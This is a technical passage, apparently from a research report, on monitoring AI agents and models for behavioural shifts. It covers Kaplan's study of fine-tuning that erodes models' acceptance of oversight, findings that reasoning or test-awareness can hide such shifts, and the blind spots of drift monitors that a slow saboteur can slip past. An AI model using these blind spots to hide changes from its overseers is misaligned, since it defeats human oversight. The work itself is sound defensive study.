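The operator of agent A should accept false alarms after one in five harmless edits, while the operator of agent B should use the strictest of the three thresholds. More sessions would reduce misses at any false-alarm rate, which would help the operator of agent A most. Kaplan notes that when misses are more harmful, a monitor should be designed to detect more than 80% of shifts, which requires more questions.

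This calculation leaves out how engineers react to false alarms. Singh points out that if they see too many, they start to ignore alerts or switch them off, and then they miss real shifts. But a low false-alarm rate doesn't prove that a detector is good. In Singh's tests, a monitor using maximum mean discrepancy with default settings hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it also detected almost none of the shifts Singh had introduced.

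A false alarm is less disruptive if the first response leaves the agent running. In *Recursive Governance*, when a value is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times it, a person reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. The agent goes offline only if the value is higher or the problem persists for a set number of days. The simulation did not really test this rule, because no agent's value fell in the range that calls for a review. All ten unchanged agents stayed below 0.9 times the threshold, and all seven altered ones were above 3.3 times. An operator can replace the fixed factor of 1.5 with a second percentile from the unchanged agent, such as the value that only one comparison in 1,000 exceeds.

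## Testing the measurement on changes of known size

If an operator edits an agent's prompt, runs the comparison with a well-chosen threshold and gets no alarm, the agent may not have changed, or the comparison may be unable to detect the change, perhaps because a script loads the "before" file twice or because no probe touches the behaviour that changed. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to check that the measurement gives roughly zero on an unchanged agent and a clear difference after a deliberate change. Kaplan compares this to checking a laboratory scale by weighing one object twice and then weighing a standard 100-gram weight.

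Even a high detection rate is hard to interpret if nobody deliberately changed the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that condenses each trace into a short list of numbers and reportedly detects behavioural changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for a pass-or-fail test. However, the paper describes no deliberate change behind these figures and lists experiments with injected faults as still in preparation. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the 86% were real changes and how many were false alarms.

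### Kaplan's design

Kaplan's study from October 2026 includes both checks. It covers two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. The probes measure two dispositions, or stable tendencies. Thirty questions about self-interest test whether a model declines resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need, and thirty questions about oversight test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six wordings, which gives 180 probes per disposition. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, in one wording each. A larger Llama model labels every reply as aligned or not.

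Kaplan picked the two dispositions because they had changed most clearly in a small trial, then wrote new questions for them. The new questions were a sensible precaution, because a measure chosen for its large change has often changed partly by chance. Self-interest scores fell by about 18 percentage points in the trial and 12 with the new questions.

Kaplan created changes of known size by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions with answers. All the answers were correct in the 0% version, and subtly harmful answers replaced between 1% and 100% of them in the other versions. The questions and the amount of training were the same in every version, so only the share of harmful answers differed.

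The main comparisons use the 0% version as the baseline instead of the original model, because fine-tuning has effects of its own. After training on correct medical advice alone, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. A comparison with the original models would have included these drops in the measured effect of the harmful advice.

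### The null test in practice

Each of 40 configurations (a model with its fine-tuning and settings) answered every probe twice. The same judge labelled both sets of answers, so the true difference between them is zero whatever the judge's biases. On self-interest, the measured difference averaged 0.6 points, and single differences were typically about 3 points. About two of the 40 95% confidence intervals should exclude zero by chance, and two did. One interval excluded zero for oversight, and none did for harmful requests.

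This test does not cover everything that can vary between two rounds of probes. For example, Kaplan found a difference of 2.8 points between server instances. It shrank to 0.3 without the replies that misunderstood the question and took no position, so much of it may have come from how the judge labelled odd replies. An operator should include different days and servers in the null test if the real comparison will span them.

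A null test can also run the software that carries out a change while keeping the agent's behaviour the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, did this for speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft several tokens. The full model then accepts or replaces them under a rule that provably preserves its output probabilities. The true difference is therefore zero apart from tiny rounding effects, and any larger measured difference points to a fault in the software. During development, the check exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality.

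In the final experiments, the measurement was +0.05 points on a seven-point scale for Qwen, which is consistent with zero. For Llama it was −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01, which excludes zero. The Llama deficit was concentrated in hard problems, where the answers were also longer, but Kaplan could not establish the cause.

For context compression, Kaplan suggests a compressor that returns the context unchanged. An operator can test compaction this way by running the whole procedure, including the pause, save and restart, with the full history in place of the summary. If the probes still show a shift, the summary can't be the cause.

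### How small a change the probes can detect

If a shift must be at least 2.8 standard errors to be detectable, Kaplan could detect a self-interest shift of about 3 points with 30 questions in Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time. Qwen with reasoning off gave the aligned answer about 85% of the time and Llama about 63%, and their smallest detectable shifts on the two dispositions were between 6.5 and 11 points. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shifts were 11 to 23 points.

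The difference arises largely because the variance of a yes-or-no answer depends on its probability. If an answer has probability $p$ of being aligned, its variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.05 at 95%, 0.13 at 85% and 0.23 at 63%. Detecting a 5-point shift in the more variable models would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

Using a more consistent judge would reduce the standard error much less than adding questions would. In six self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. If the judge's share is 7%, a perfectly consistent judge would shrink the standard error by less than 4%, while doubling the number of questions would shrink it by 29%. When Kaplan had 600 replies labelled a second time, 98.5% of the labels were the same. But consistent labels can still be wrong, and a separate judge of medical advice recognised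 only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so Kaplan's rates of harmful advice are underestimates.

Rare behaviour needs far more data. Suppose a study reports that a model's misaligned answers rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. The number of independent replies needed from each version, to detect this difference 80% of the time, is

$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.0129}{0.005^2}\approx 4{,}000$$

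With 4,000 replies a side, the expected number of misaligned answers is 16 before the change and 36 after it. With 400, the expected numbers are 1.6 and 3.6, and chance can easily reverse their order. Replies to rewordings of one question are also correlated, which multiplied the variance by up to three in Kaplan's data, so a study could need 12,000 replies a side. Asking a few questions many times doesn't solve this. Kaplan points out that the standard test from Betley and colleagues has eight questions, so it has only eight independent units however many replies a study collects.

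### A shift that appears only with reasoning off

The first three rows of this table give the change in the rate of aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points relative to the 0% version. The last row gives the measured shift in Qwen's internal state, as a share of the shift at 100% harmful data.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
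| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen's internal "power-seeking" reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen trained on 75% harmful data was indistinguishable from the 0% version, and the 90% interval for the difference lay within ±3 points. With reasoning off, the same model gave aligned answers 30 points less often. On medical questions that were not in its training data, it gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. A safety test run in the default configuration, with reasoning on, would have passed this model, which gets much worse if someone switches reasoning off to save money.

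The internal readings come from a method by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. It gives a model 150 inputs with instructions that encourage a trait and 150 with instructions that discourage it, and records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. If $\bar h^+$ and $\bar h^-$ are the two averages, the trait's direction $d$ and the shift $\Delta s$ of a fine-tuned model are

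$$d=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert},\qquad \Delta s=(\bar h_{\text{after}}-\bar h_{\text{before}})\cdot d$$

where the last two averages are over 115 neutral prompts. Nghiem and colleagues combined seven such shifts into a monitor and tried it on three training sets it had not seen. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved stages of training) and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

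The steady rise in the last row of the table supports the view that Qwen's weights had changed long before its reasoned answers did. But a rise by itself is not evidence of harm. Correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as harmful advice then moved it, although the model's answers became no more self-interested. Two training runs on the same data also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. The method needs access to a model's internals, so customers of closed models can't use it, but Kaplan got much of the same information from the answers alone by switching off the reasoning.

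Even a little reasoning hid much of the shift. When Kaplan capped the reasoning at 256 tokens, often cutting it off midway, the shift at 75% harmful data fell from 21 points to 5. At 100% it fell from 40 points to 20, and longer reasoning reduced it only to about 16. Differences between servers can't explain this, because each comparison was made within a single server instance.

Even with 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a detectable shift of about 4 points remained at 75%. The main experiment may have missed it because Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and the longest reasoning seems to come with more shifted answers.

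### Three possible explanations

Kaplan offers three explanations for the effect of reasoning, and more than one may be true.

The training may have mainly affected direct answers, because the examples contained no reasoning. Any reasoning phase would then move Qwen back towards a mode that the training had barely touched. To test this, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one repeated empty sentence. At 75% harmful data, the shift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with real reasoning. This supports the explanation only weakly, because just one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning on self-interest was statistically significant. Fine-tuning on answers that include reasoning would test it more directly.

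Reasoning may also let the model's original safety training override a newly learned inclination, which would explain why real reasoning hid more of the shift than filler did. The content of the reasoning is consistent with this. At 75% harmful data, the reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, and only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. However, the judge that labelled the reasoning had been checked only on answers.

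Scores close to 100% could also hide differences between versions. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the 0% version's aligned rate rose from 84% to 97%. Kaplan argues that this ceiling explains only part of the effect, and a rough calculation supports this. With reasoning off, the 75% training cut the odds of an aligned answer from about 7.2:1 to 1.35:1, a factor of 5.3. With reasoning on, the same factor would have lowered the aligned rate by about 12 points, from 96.6% to 84%, but the measured fall was 1.2 points.

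Reasoning doesn't always make a model's answers safer. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), Qwen3-32B gave misaligned responses to 30% of HarmBench requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning reduced risk in mid-sized Qwen3 models but increased it in the smallest and largest. Both papers compare the two settings within one version of a model, so their results don't show whether reasoning would hide a shift between versions. An operator can't know in advance which setting will reveal such a shift, so they should run the probes in both settings where the model allows it.

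A probe can also miss a shift because of the wording around it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the eight standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The rate rose to 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python code template that resembled the training data. With the same prompt, the rate was 22% even when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. An operator who knows what an agent was trained on should therefore write some probes in the format of that training data.

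### How far Kaplan's results apply

Kaplan's probes look like tests, although answers to the most test-like ones shifted no more than answers to the others. To see whether Qwen recognised the probes as tests, Kaplan counted how often its reasoning mentioned being tested. This happened on 11% to 15% of probes for the original model and the versions trained on medical advice. The rate rose to 75% when 100 exchanges with harmful medical answers preceded each probe, but the self-interest answers in that condition did not shift.

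Evidence from other models is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites one study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual, and another in which this awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. A model that deliberately hides a change during tests would defeat any probe it can recognise. Probes based on real requests are harder to recognise, but Kaplan had none to compare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* recommends simulated use alongside traditional tests, partly because those tests may cover too few situations.

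The condition with 100 harmful exchanges did cause Qwen to leave 55 of 790 probes unanswered, because it reasoned until it ran out of tokens. It left none unanswered when the exchanges contained correct advice. A monitor that scores only finished answers would miss this difference, so monitors should count unfinished runs separately.

The two models have only 8 and 9 billion parameters, and most doses were each tested in a single training run. All the main experiments used chat questions, with no tools to call. The limit of about 3 points therefore doesn't show how small a change in an agent's tool use an operator could detect. Each operator has to find that out by making deliberate changes to their own agent.

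### Grading the changes

Testing a detector on a series of changes from small to large shows the size below which it stops working. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built such a series, called TinyChange, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 examples, adding noise to its weights, or removing anywhere from about a thousandth of its weights to all of them. They compared each of five original models 1,000 times with itself and 1,000 times with each of its altered versions.

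The test by Gao and colleagues reliably detected the removal of weights only when half of them were gone. A set of 100 algebra questions did so when one sixteenth were gone, and the researchers' own method, which uses the token probabilities that some providers return, did so at about one thousandth. An operator can therefore express how much more sensitive one detector is than another as a ratio.

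The nominal size of a change may not match its actual size. One step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The measured effect of a change also depends on the test. In the study of output quality, Kaplan predicted from earlier measurements that two ways of skipping part of a model's computation would lose 0.59 and 1.05 points. The measured losses were larger, at 1.07 and 1.67 points, because the new test used random sampling and included harder problems.

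### A recipe for an agent

Bhardwaj's catalogue of deliberate changes is useful even though the detection figures are not. It covers an agent's prompt, tools, model and context, and the changes range from subtle to severe. Changing one component at a time shows which kinds of change the measurement can detect. For an agent that tidies an inbox, the list could look like this:

| Part | No real change | Small change | Large change |
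|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Save the same text again | Weaken "must wait for approval" to "should" | Delete the instruction to wait |
| Memory | Rewrite the same notes | Add a note that the user is impatient | Delete all the notes |
| Tools | Reconnect the same tools | List them in a different order | Remove the search tool |
| Model | Use a second connection to the same model | Lower the reasoning setting | Switch to a much smaller model |
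| History | "Compact" it without removing anything | Drop the oldest tenth | Drop the oldest half |

The labels "small" and "large" are guesses until the operator has measured the effects. The procedure is:

1. Run the comparison for the "no real change" column, on several days, and check that it raises no more false alarms than the threshold allows.
2. Make one change at a time, on a copy of the agent with simulated tools.
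3. Check that the change took effect. If a tool's description also tells the agent to wait for approval, deleting the line from the prompt may do nothing.
4. Write down the expected shift, then run the full comparison of probe answers, tool counts and arguments with each reasoning setting the agent may use.
5. Repeat the comparison with fresh sessions and record how often each measure raises an alarm.

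*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) gives criteria for choosing faulty prompts: a careless developer could plausibly have written the prompt, it breaks a safety or correctness requirement, and a probe can confirm that the fault is active. The paper uses a separate coding agent to write these prompts, such as one that skips authorisation checks. If every existing test passes on a faulty prompt, the tests don't cover that fault.

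To test smaller changes, the operator can mix sessions from the altered agent with sessions from the unchanged one. Suppose that without the instruction to wait, the agent makes unapproved deletions in 30% of sessions, as in the compaction experiment by Wang and colleagues, and that the unchanged agent never does. If 5 of the 50 sessions in an "after" batch come from the altered agent, the batch has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of containing at least one unapproved deletion. With 2 altered sessions, the chance is 51%. An alarm for any unapproved deletion would usually detect a fault that affects 10% of sessions, but would have only about an even chance of detecting one that affects 4%. Comparing overall tool shares would probably detect neither.

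Mixing reuses stored traces, so it takes almost no extra work. It simulates a fault that affects only some sessions, so a slight change in every session needs a separate test. If even the large change to some part of the agent triggers no alarm, the operator needs new probes or another measure for that part before relying on the absence of an alarm.

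## Checking repeatedly and combining several measures

A false-alarm rate of 5% is reasonable for an operator who runs one comparison after one edit. A monitor for unannounced changes runs every day, usually on several measures. Suppose it tests five independent measures (say probe answers, tool shares, arguments, answer length and refusals), each at the 5% level. If the agent never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

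$$1-0.95^5\approx 0.23$$

Over 30 days the monitor runs 150 tests and raises about 7.5 false alarms.

### Corrections for several measures

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the five measures then raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most 0.01, and the daily chance of a false alarm falls to 4.9%.

Holm's version flags everything that Bonferroni flags and sometimes more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/5, the second with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni flags one measure and Holm flags two. Bhardwaj uses Holm's version in AgentAssay to combine the results of several test scenarios before a new version of an agent goes live.

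Both corrections still work when the measures are correlated, but they are stricter than necessary. If an agent starts writing longer answers, the embeddings of those answers will also shift, so the tests for length and embeddings partly repeat each other. A permutation test can account for this. The operator repeatedly shuffles the session labels, recomputes all five measures after each shuffle, and records the largest standardised difference. The largest difference in the real data counts as evidence of a change only if it exceeds most of the recorded values.

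Corrections of this kind work poorly when checks are repeated over a long period. A month of daily checks requires dividing the 0.05 threshold by 150, so a measure needs a p-value below 0.00033. For a year, the limit is 0.000027, and a permutation test needs at least 36,499 shuffles to reach it. The operator also has to fix the number of checks in advance.

Many teams don't correct for repeated checking. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the effect on an AI judge that re-scored human-labelled answers 240 times in each stream of data. After every new score, a standard test compared a moving window of recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level. When the judge never changed, the test still raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

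### Evidence that can be checked at any time

A sequential test lets the operator check the evidence after every result and stop when it is strong enough. The classic example is Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two success rates chosen in advance, such as 90% and 80%. The operator keeps a running product that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.2/0.1 = 2 after each failure and by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 after each success. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, the operator concludes that the success rate has declined if the product reaches 18, or that it has not if the product falls to about 0.105.

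The SPRT suits a release test, which has to end with a decision. E-values are better for a monitor, which may run for years and whose operator rarely knows what the changed agent will look like. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) defines an e-value as a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a fair one-dollar bet that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the payout has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars.

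If the gambler keeps reinvesting and every bet is fair given all earlier results, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Wang (2023), in *A tiny review on e-values and e-processes*, attributes this result to Ville, who published it in 1939. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm can therefore check the total as often as they like and raise the alarm when it reaches 20.

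A p-value can be converted into an e-value. Any decreasing function of p will do if its average over p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One such function is

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

| p-value | e-value |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

One result of p = 0.01 gives 5, which is not enough for an alarm. A second such result raises the product to 5 × 5 = 25, which is above the threshold of 20. A single check triggers the alarm only if its p-value is 0.000625 or less.

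The conversion wastes evidence, so betting on the raw results is better where possible. Suppose an agent has asked for approval in 90% of runs on a borderline probe. A bet that this rate has fallen could multiply the running total by 0.8 whenever the agent asks and by 2.8 whenever it doesn't. The bet is fair because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1. If the agent fails to ask three times in a row, the total is multiplied by 2.8³ ≈ 22, which is enough to raise an alarm. If the rate falls to 60%, the alarm typically comes after about 11 runs. The operator may change the size of each bet, but only on the basis of earlier results.

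Li tested the betting method with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. It raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams on both datasets. It detected a real update to the judge model, which had made the scores slightly more lenient, in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A classical detector that Li had carefully calibrated to the same false-alarm rate detected the update in 8% and 40% of runs, respectively.

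A running product shrinks while the agent's behaviour stays the same, which makes it slower to detect a later change. With the formula above, each check during such a period typically multiplies the product by 0.82. After 30 days without a change, the product will be near 0.003, and detecting a change will then take six results of p = 0.01 instead of two.

The usual fix is to reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a family of detectors that do this, called e-detectors. Resetting weakens the guarantee because each reset creates another chance of a false alarm. If the alarm threshold is 1/α, at least 1/α checks pass on average before a false alarm. With daily checks, a threshold of 20 could therefore mean a false alarm every 20 days. An operator who wants at most about one a year can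 set the threshold at 365, which four results of p = 0.01 would exceed.

### When the results may be multiplied

Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however the results depend on each other. Multiplication needs more. The e-values must either be independent or satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[E_k \mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1}]\le 1$$

In words, whatever the earlier results were, the next bet must still be fair.

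Comparing every new sample with the same baseline generally breaks this condition. The baseline is also a sample and may be unusual by chance, in which case every later sample will look different from it. So a low p-value on Monday is partly evidence of an odd baseline, which makes a low p-value on Tuesday more likely even if the agent has not changed.

The effect can be large. Suppose a single measure has normally distributed noise, the samples on both sides of the comparison are equally large, and the baseline is two standard errors from the truth. The product of the converted p-values then typically passes 20 after about nine checks. About one in 22 baselines is at least that far off. The product grows without limit for any baseline more than about 1.4 standard errors off, and about 16% of baselines are, so the chance of an eventual false alarm is at least 16% instead of the intended 5%.

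Betting on raw results has the same problem if the 90% in the approval example is only an estimate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly notes that when a monitor estimates its betting odds from a calibration sample, the exact guarantee becomes one that holds only with high probability over that sample. Li's experiment mostly avoided this problem because it reused stored scores, which gave the judge's exact baseline average. An operator won't have that exact figure.

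There are several ways round it:

- Use a fresh baseline sample for each check. This works after an edit or a compaction, when the operator can still run the old version.
- Make the baseline much larger than each new sample. This shrinks the error without removing it, so the guarantee is only approximate.
- Keep the shared baseline but get the p-value from ranks. The operator measures the distance from the baseline to each new sample and ranks the newest distance among all the earlier ones.

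The third method works because an unusual baseline affects all the distances alike. If nothing has changed, the newest distance is equally likely to have any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were, so multiplication is valid. However, the monitor needs 99 earlier checks before it can produce a p-value as low as 0.01, because that is the p-value of the largest of 100 distances.

Averaging over time also avoids the problem, but it is too weak for most purposes. If p = 0.01 every day, each day contributes a five, so the average stays at five and never reaches 20.

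### Stability Monitor

The monitor by Leshin and colleagues, presented at the CAIS 2026 conference under the name Stability Monitor, is a working example of repeated checking. It watches a commercial endpoint from outside:

1. It sends a fixed set of prompts, several times each, for a total of 800 short requests. This usually takes under ten minutes.
2. It converts the first token of each answer into an embedding. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the monitor skips that part. The 800 embeddings together are the endpoint's fingerprint.
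3. Every few hours it takes a new fingerprint, computes the energy distance from the baseline for each prompt, and adds these up.
4. It shuffles the embeddings between the two fingerprints, prompt by prompt, to get a p-value.
5. It uses e-values to combine all the p-values since the baseline.
6. If the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the newest fingerprint the baseline.

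Unlike B3IT, the monitor uses the same prompts for every model, so it does not have to search for new ones after a change. But it measures only how answers begin, so it would not detect a change in an agent that still opens with "I'll" but now deletes the wrong emails.

Leshin and colleagues tested the monitor on models they hosted themselves, with a fingerprint every hour:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until alarm |
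|---|---|---|
| Different model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Newer version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Different serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Fewer digits per weight | Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The last row shows that accumulated evidence can raise an alarm even when no single p-value would. If the monitor used the formula above with a threshold of 20, p-values of around 0.18 would have been enough.

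Because the monitor compares every fingerprint with the same baseline, a slightly odd baseline could also produce an alarm after 18 checks, even if nothing had changed. Whether this is a risk depends on how the monitor combines the evidence from those checks. Leshin and colleagues don't give the formula, and refer instead to Wang's review and to a textbook by Ramdas and Wang (2025), *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. If they multiply the e-values from successive checks, the usual guarantee does not apply. They report no false alarms, but each test had only "a few" fingerprints before the change, too few to reveal a slow build-up. Running the monitor for several weeks on an untouched local model, with many different baselines, would show whether the baseline alone can cause false alarms.

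In commercial use, the monitor found large differences between companies hosting the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, but no fingerprint of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, did. In December, the monitor flagged a change at Parasail, which confirmed it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

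The Parasail case is good evidence that the alarms can reflect real changes. The DeepInfra result is harder to interpret because an endpoint that spreads requests over different machines may give a different mixture of answers each time, even if nobody has changed anything. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to distinguish a change from permanent instability. Their permutation test also shuffles individual answers, although answers collected within the same ten minutes share the same server conditions. This makes ordinary variation look smaller than it is, as it does with tool calls from one session.

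### Does an unstable endpoint change an agent's tool use?

Project VAIL, the group behind the monitor, later looked for an effect of instability on agents in *Misbehaving Agents & The Impacts of Extreme Instability*. The researchers picked two groups of endpoints. All the endpoints in a group served the same model, but one had far more unstable fingerprints than the others. They repeatedly asked each endpoint, at temperature 0, whether it needed to consult an external reference to answer a question. They then measured the flip rate, which is the share of consecutive answers that switched between yes and no.

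The endpoints with extremely unstable fingerprints also changed their answers more often. The link is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only two unusual endpoints, and a yes-or-no question stood in for an agent's decision to call a tool. A flip rate also measures unsteadiness, so it can miss a lasting change. An endpoint that answers "no" for a month and "yes" for the next month has flipped only once, although an agent relying on it would now behave differently.

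### Moving and fixed baselines

Stability Monitor replaces its baseline automatically after every alarm. This prevents one change from setting off alarms repeatedly, but it also means the changed behaviour becomes the baseline before anyone has reviewed it. The fingerprint that triggers an alarm is more likely than most to be unusual, so it makes a poor baseline. It would be better to wait until a person has accepted the change and then collect a new, larger sample.

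Many monitors compare each day with the preceding weeks, which can miss slow drift. Suppose the share of a coding agent's tool calls that are reads falls by half a percentage point a week, and the comparison can detect a change of 16 points. A comparison with the previous week will almost never detect the decline, even though the share will have fallen from 50% to 30% after 40 weeks. A comparison with the first week would probably have raised an alarm at around week 32.

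*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this trade-off in a simulation. Five agents running on GPT-4o-mini exchanged answers to 50 questions and stored what they learned. The answers to ten of the questions changed over time. At each step, the researchers reduced the whole group's state to one number and raised an alarm if that number left its usual range.

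The monitor repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned new facts when its range was fixed early on, but raised few when the range was based on the latest 200 steps. Helm and colleagues then turned one agent into a saboteur that gave meaningless replies up to 75% of the time. The monitor with the moving range easily detected sabotage that built up over 10 steps. It largely missed sabotage that built up over 800 steps because the range shifted along with it, even though the other agents' accuracy declined and did not recover.

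They also prove that, with stable noise, comparison against a moving baseline of *w* steps can detect a sudden lasting shift only during the first *w* steps after the shift. After that, the whole baseline comes from the changed system, and the alarm rate returns to its usual level. Accumulating evidence doesn't avoid this if the baseline keeps moving. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow saboteur.

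A fixed baseline also becomes less useful as tasks change, tools disappear, and the operator makes deliberate edits, because the comparison then mostly shows changes that everyone already knows about. It also can't show whether the agent was behaving correctly when the baseline was recorded. Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* distinguishes stability, which means behaving the same from day to day, from fidelity, which means behaving like the model its maker released, so an endpoint can be perfectly stable and still differ from the original model.

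An operator should therefore keep both a recent baseline, updated after each accepted change, and the original one:

| Recent baseline | Original baseline | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change |
| No alarm | Alarm | Slow drift, or many accepted changes adding up |
| Alarm | No alarm | A return to earlier behaviour, for example after someone undid an edit |

Two comparisons give two chances of a false alarm. To compensate, if the e-values are valid, the operator can either raise each threshold from 20 to 40 or average the two running products and compare that average with 20.

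### Combining measures without hiding them

The same averaging works for several measures. Suppose the operator keeps a running product for each of five measures, and the tool shares give p = 0.01 three days in a row. Their product is then 125. Even if the other four products were zero, the average would be 25, above the alarm threshold of 20. A Bonferroni correction would require one product to reach 5 × 20 = 100. Whenever that happens, the average is at least 20, so averaging always raises the alarm at least as early.

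The operator can also average the five e-values each day and multiply the daily averages together. The slides *What are these new e-things?* give a version in which the weights depend on earlier results. If today's e-values are 5, 1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, a plain average gives 1.6. Tomorrow the operator can give the first measure 60% of the weight and each of the others 10%. If the same five values occur again, the weighted average is 3.3. The weights for a given day must not depend on that day's results, because the operator could then favour whichever measure happened to score highest.

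AgentAssay combines the measures before testing them. It reduces each trace to 14 numbers that describe the mix of tools and actions, the length and structure of the run, the final output, errors and recoveries, and cost. It then applies Hotelling's test, which extends the familiar t-test to several measures:

$$T^2=\frac{n_b n_c}{n_b+n_c}\,(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)^\top S^{-1}(\bar f_b-\bar f_c)$$

Here $\bar f_b$ and $\bar f_c$ are the average vectors before and after the change, $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of runs, and $S$ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together.

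This test is useful because it takes the covariance matrix into account, so it can detect unusual combinations of shifts that five separate charts would miss. Suppose the number of calls and the number of tokens have a correlation of 0.8, and each shifts by half a standard deviation, with 20 runs in each group. Neither shift is significant alone. If both rise, T² is 2.8, well below the 5% threshold of about 6.7. If calls rise while tokens fall, T² is 25, because the two measures rarely move in opposite directions.

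The test compares only averages, so it may miss an agent that has become erratic, and a significant result doesn't show which measure moved. It also needs more runs than measures to estimate $S$. AgentAssay needs fewer runs because it first reduces the 14 numbers to the few combinations that vary most, but this could hide a shift in a normally steady measure.

Bhardwaj's experiments consisted of 7,605 trials with five models in online shopping, customer support and coding, and cost $227 in total. The pass-or-fail test scored 0%, compared with 86% for the 14-number test, because every model passed every time and there was no drop in pass rate to find. The 86% was measured without any deliberate change, and it is reported inconsistently, as 0.86 in a table and 0.79 in a chart and part of the text.

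The claimed savings have a similar explanation. The SPRT cut the number of runs from 100 to 22 in every repetition. This is the expected result when no run fails, because an SPRT choosing between a 100% and a 90% pass rate at the stated error rates needs exactly 22 passes in a row. An agent with occasional failures would usually need more runs. The "full system" reportedly reached 94% power with no new runs, by analysing stored traces. That can't work for a new version of an agent, and the paper says that detecting a regression requires runs of the new version.

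Rath takes a weighted average instead. The Agent Stability Index scores 12 measures from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable, and groups them by subject:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 |
| Tool use | 0.25 |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 |
| Limits on behaviour, such as length, errors and human overrides | 0.20 |

It compares windows of 50 interactions with the first 20 and raises an alarm when the index is below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

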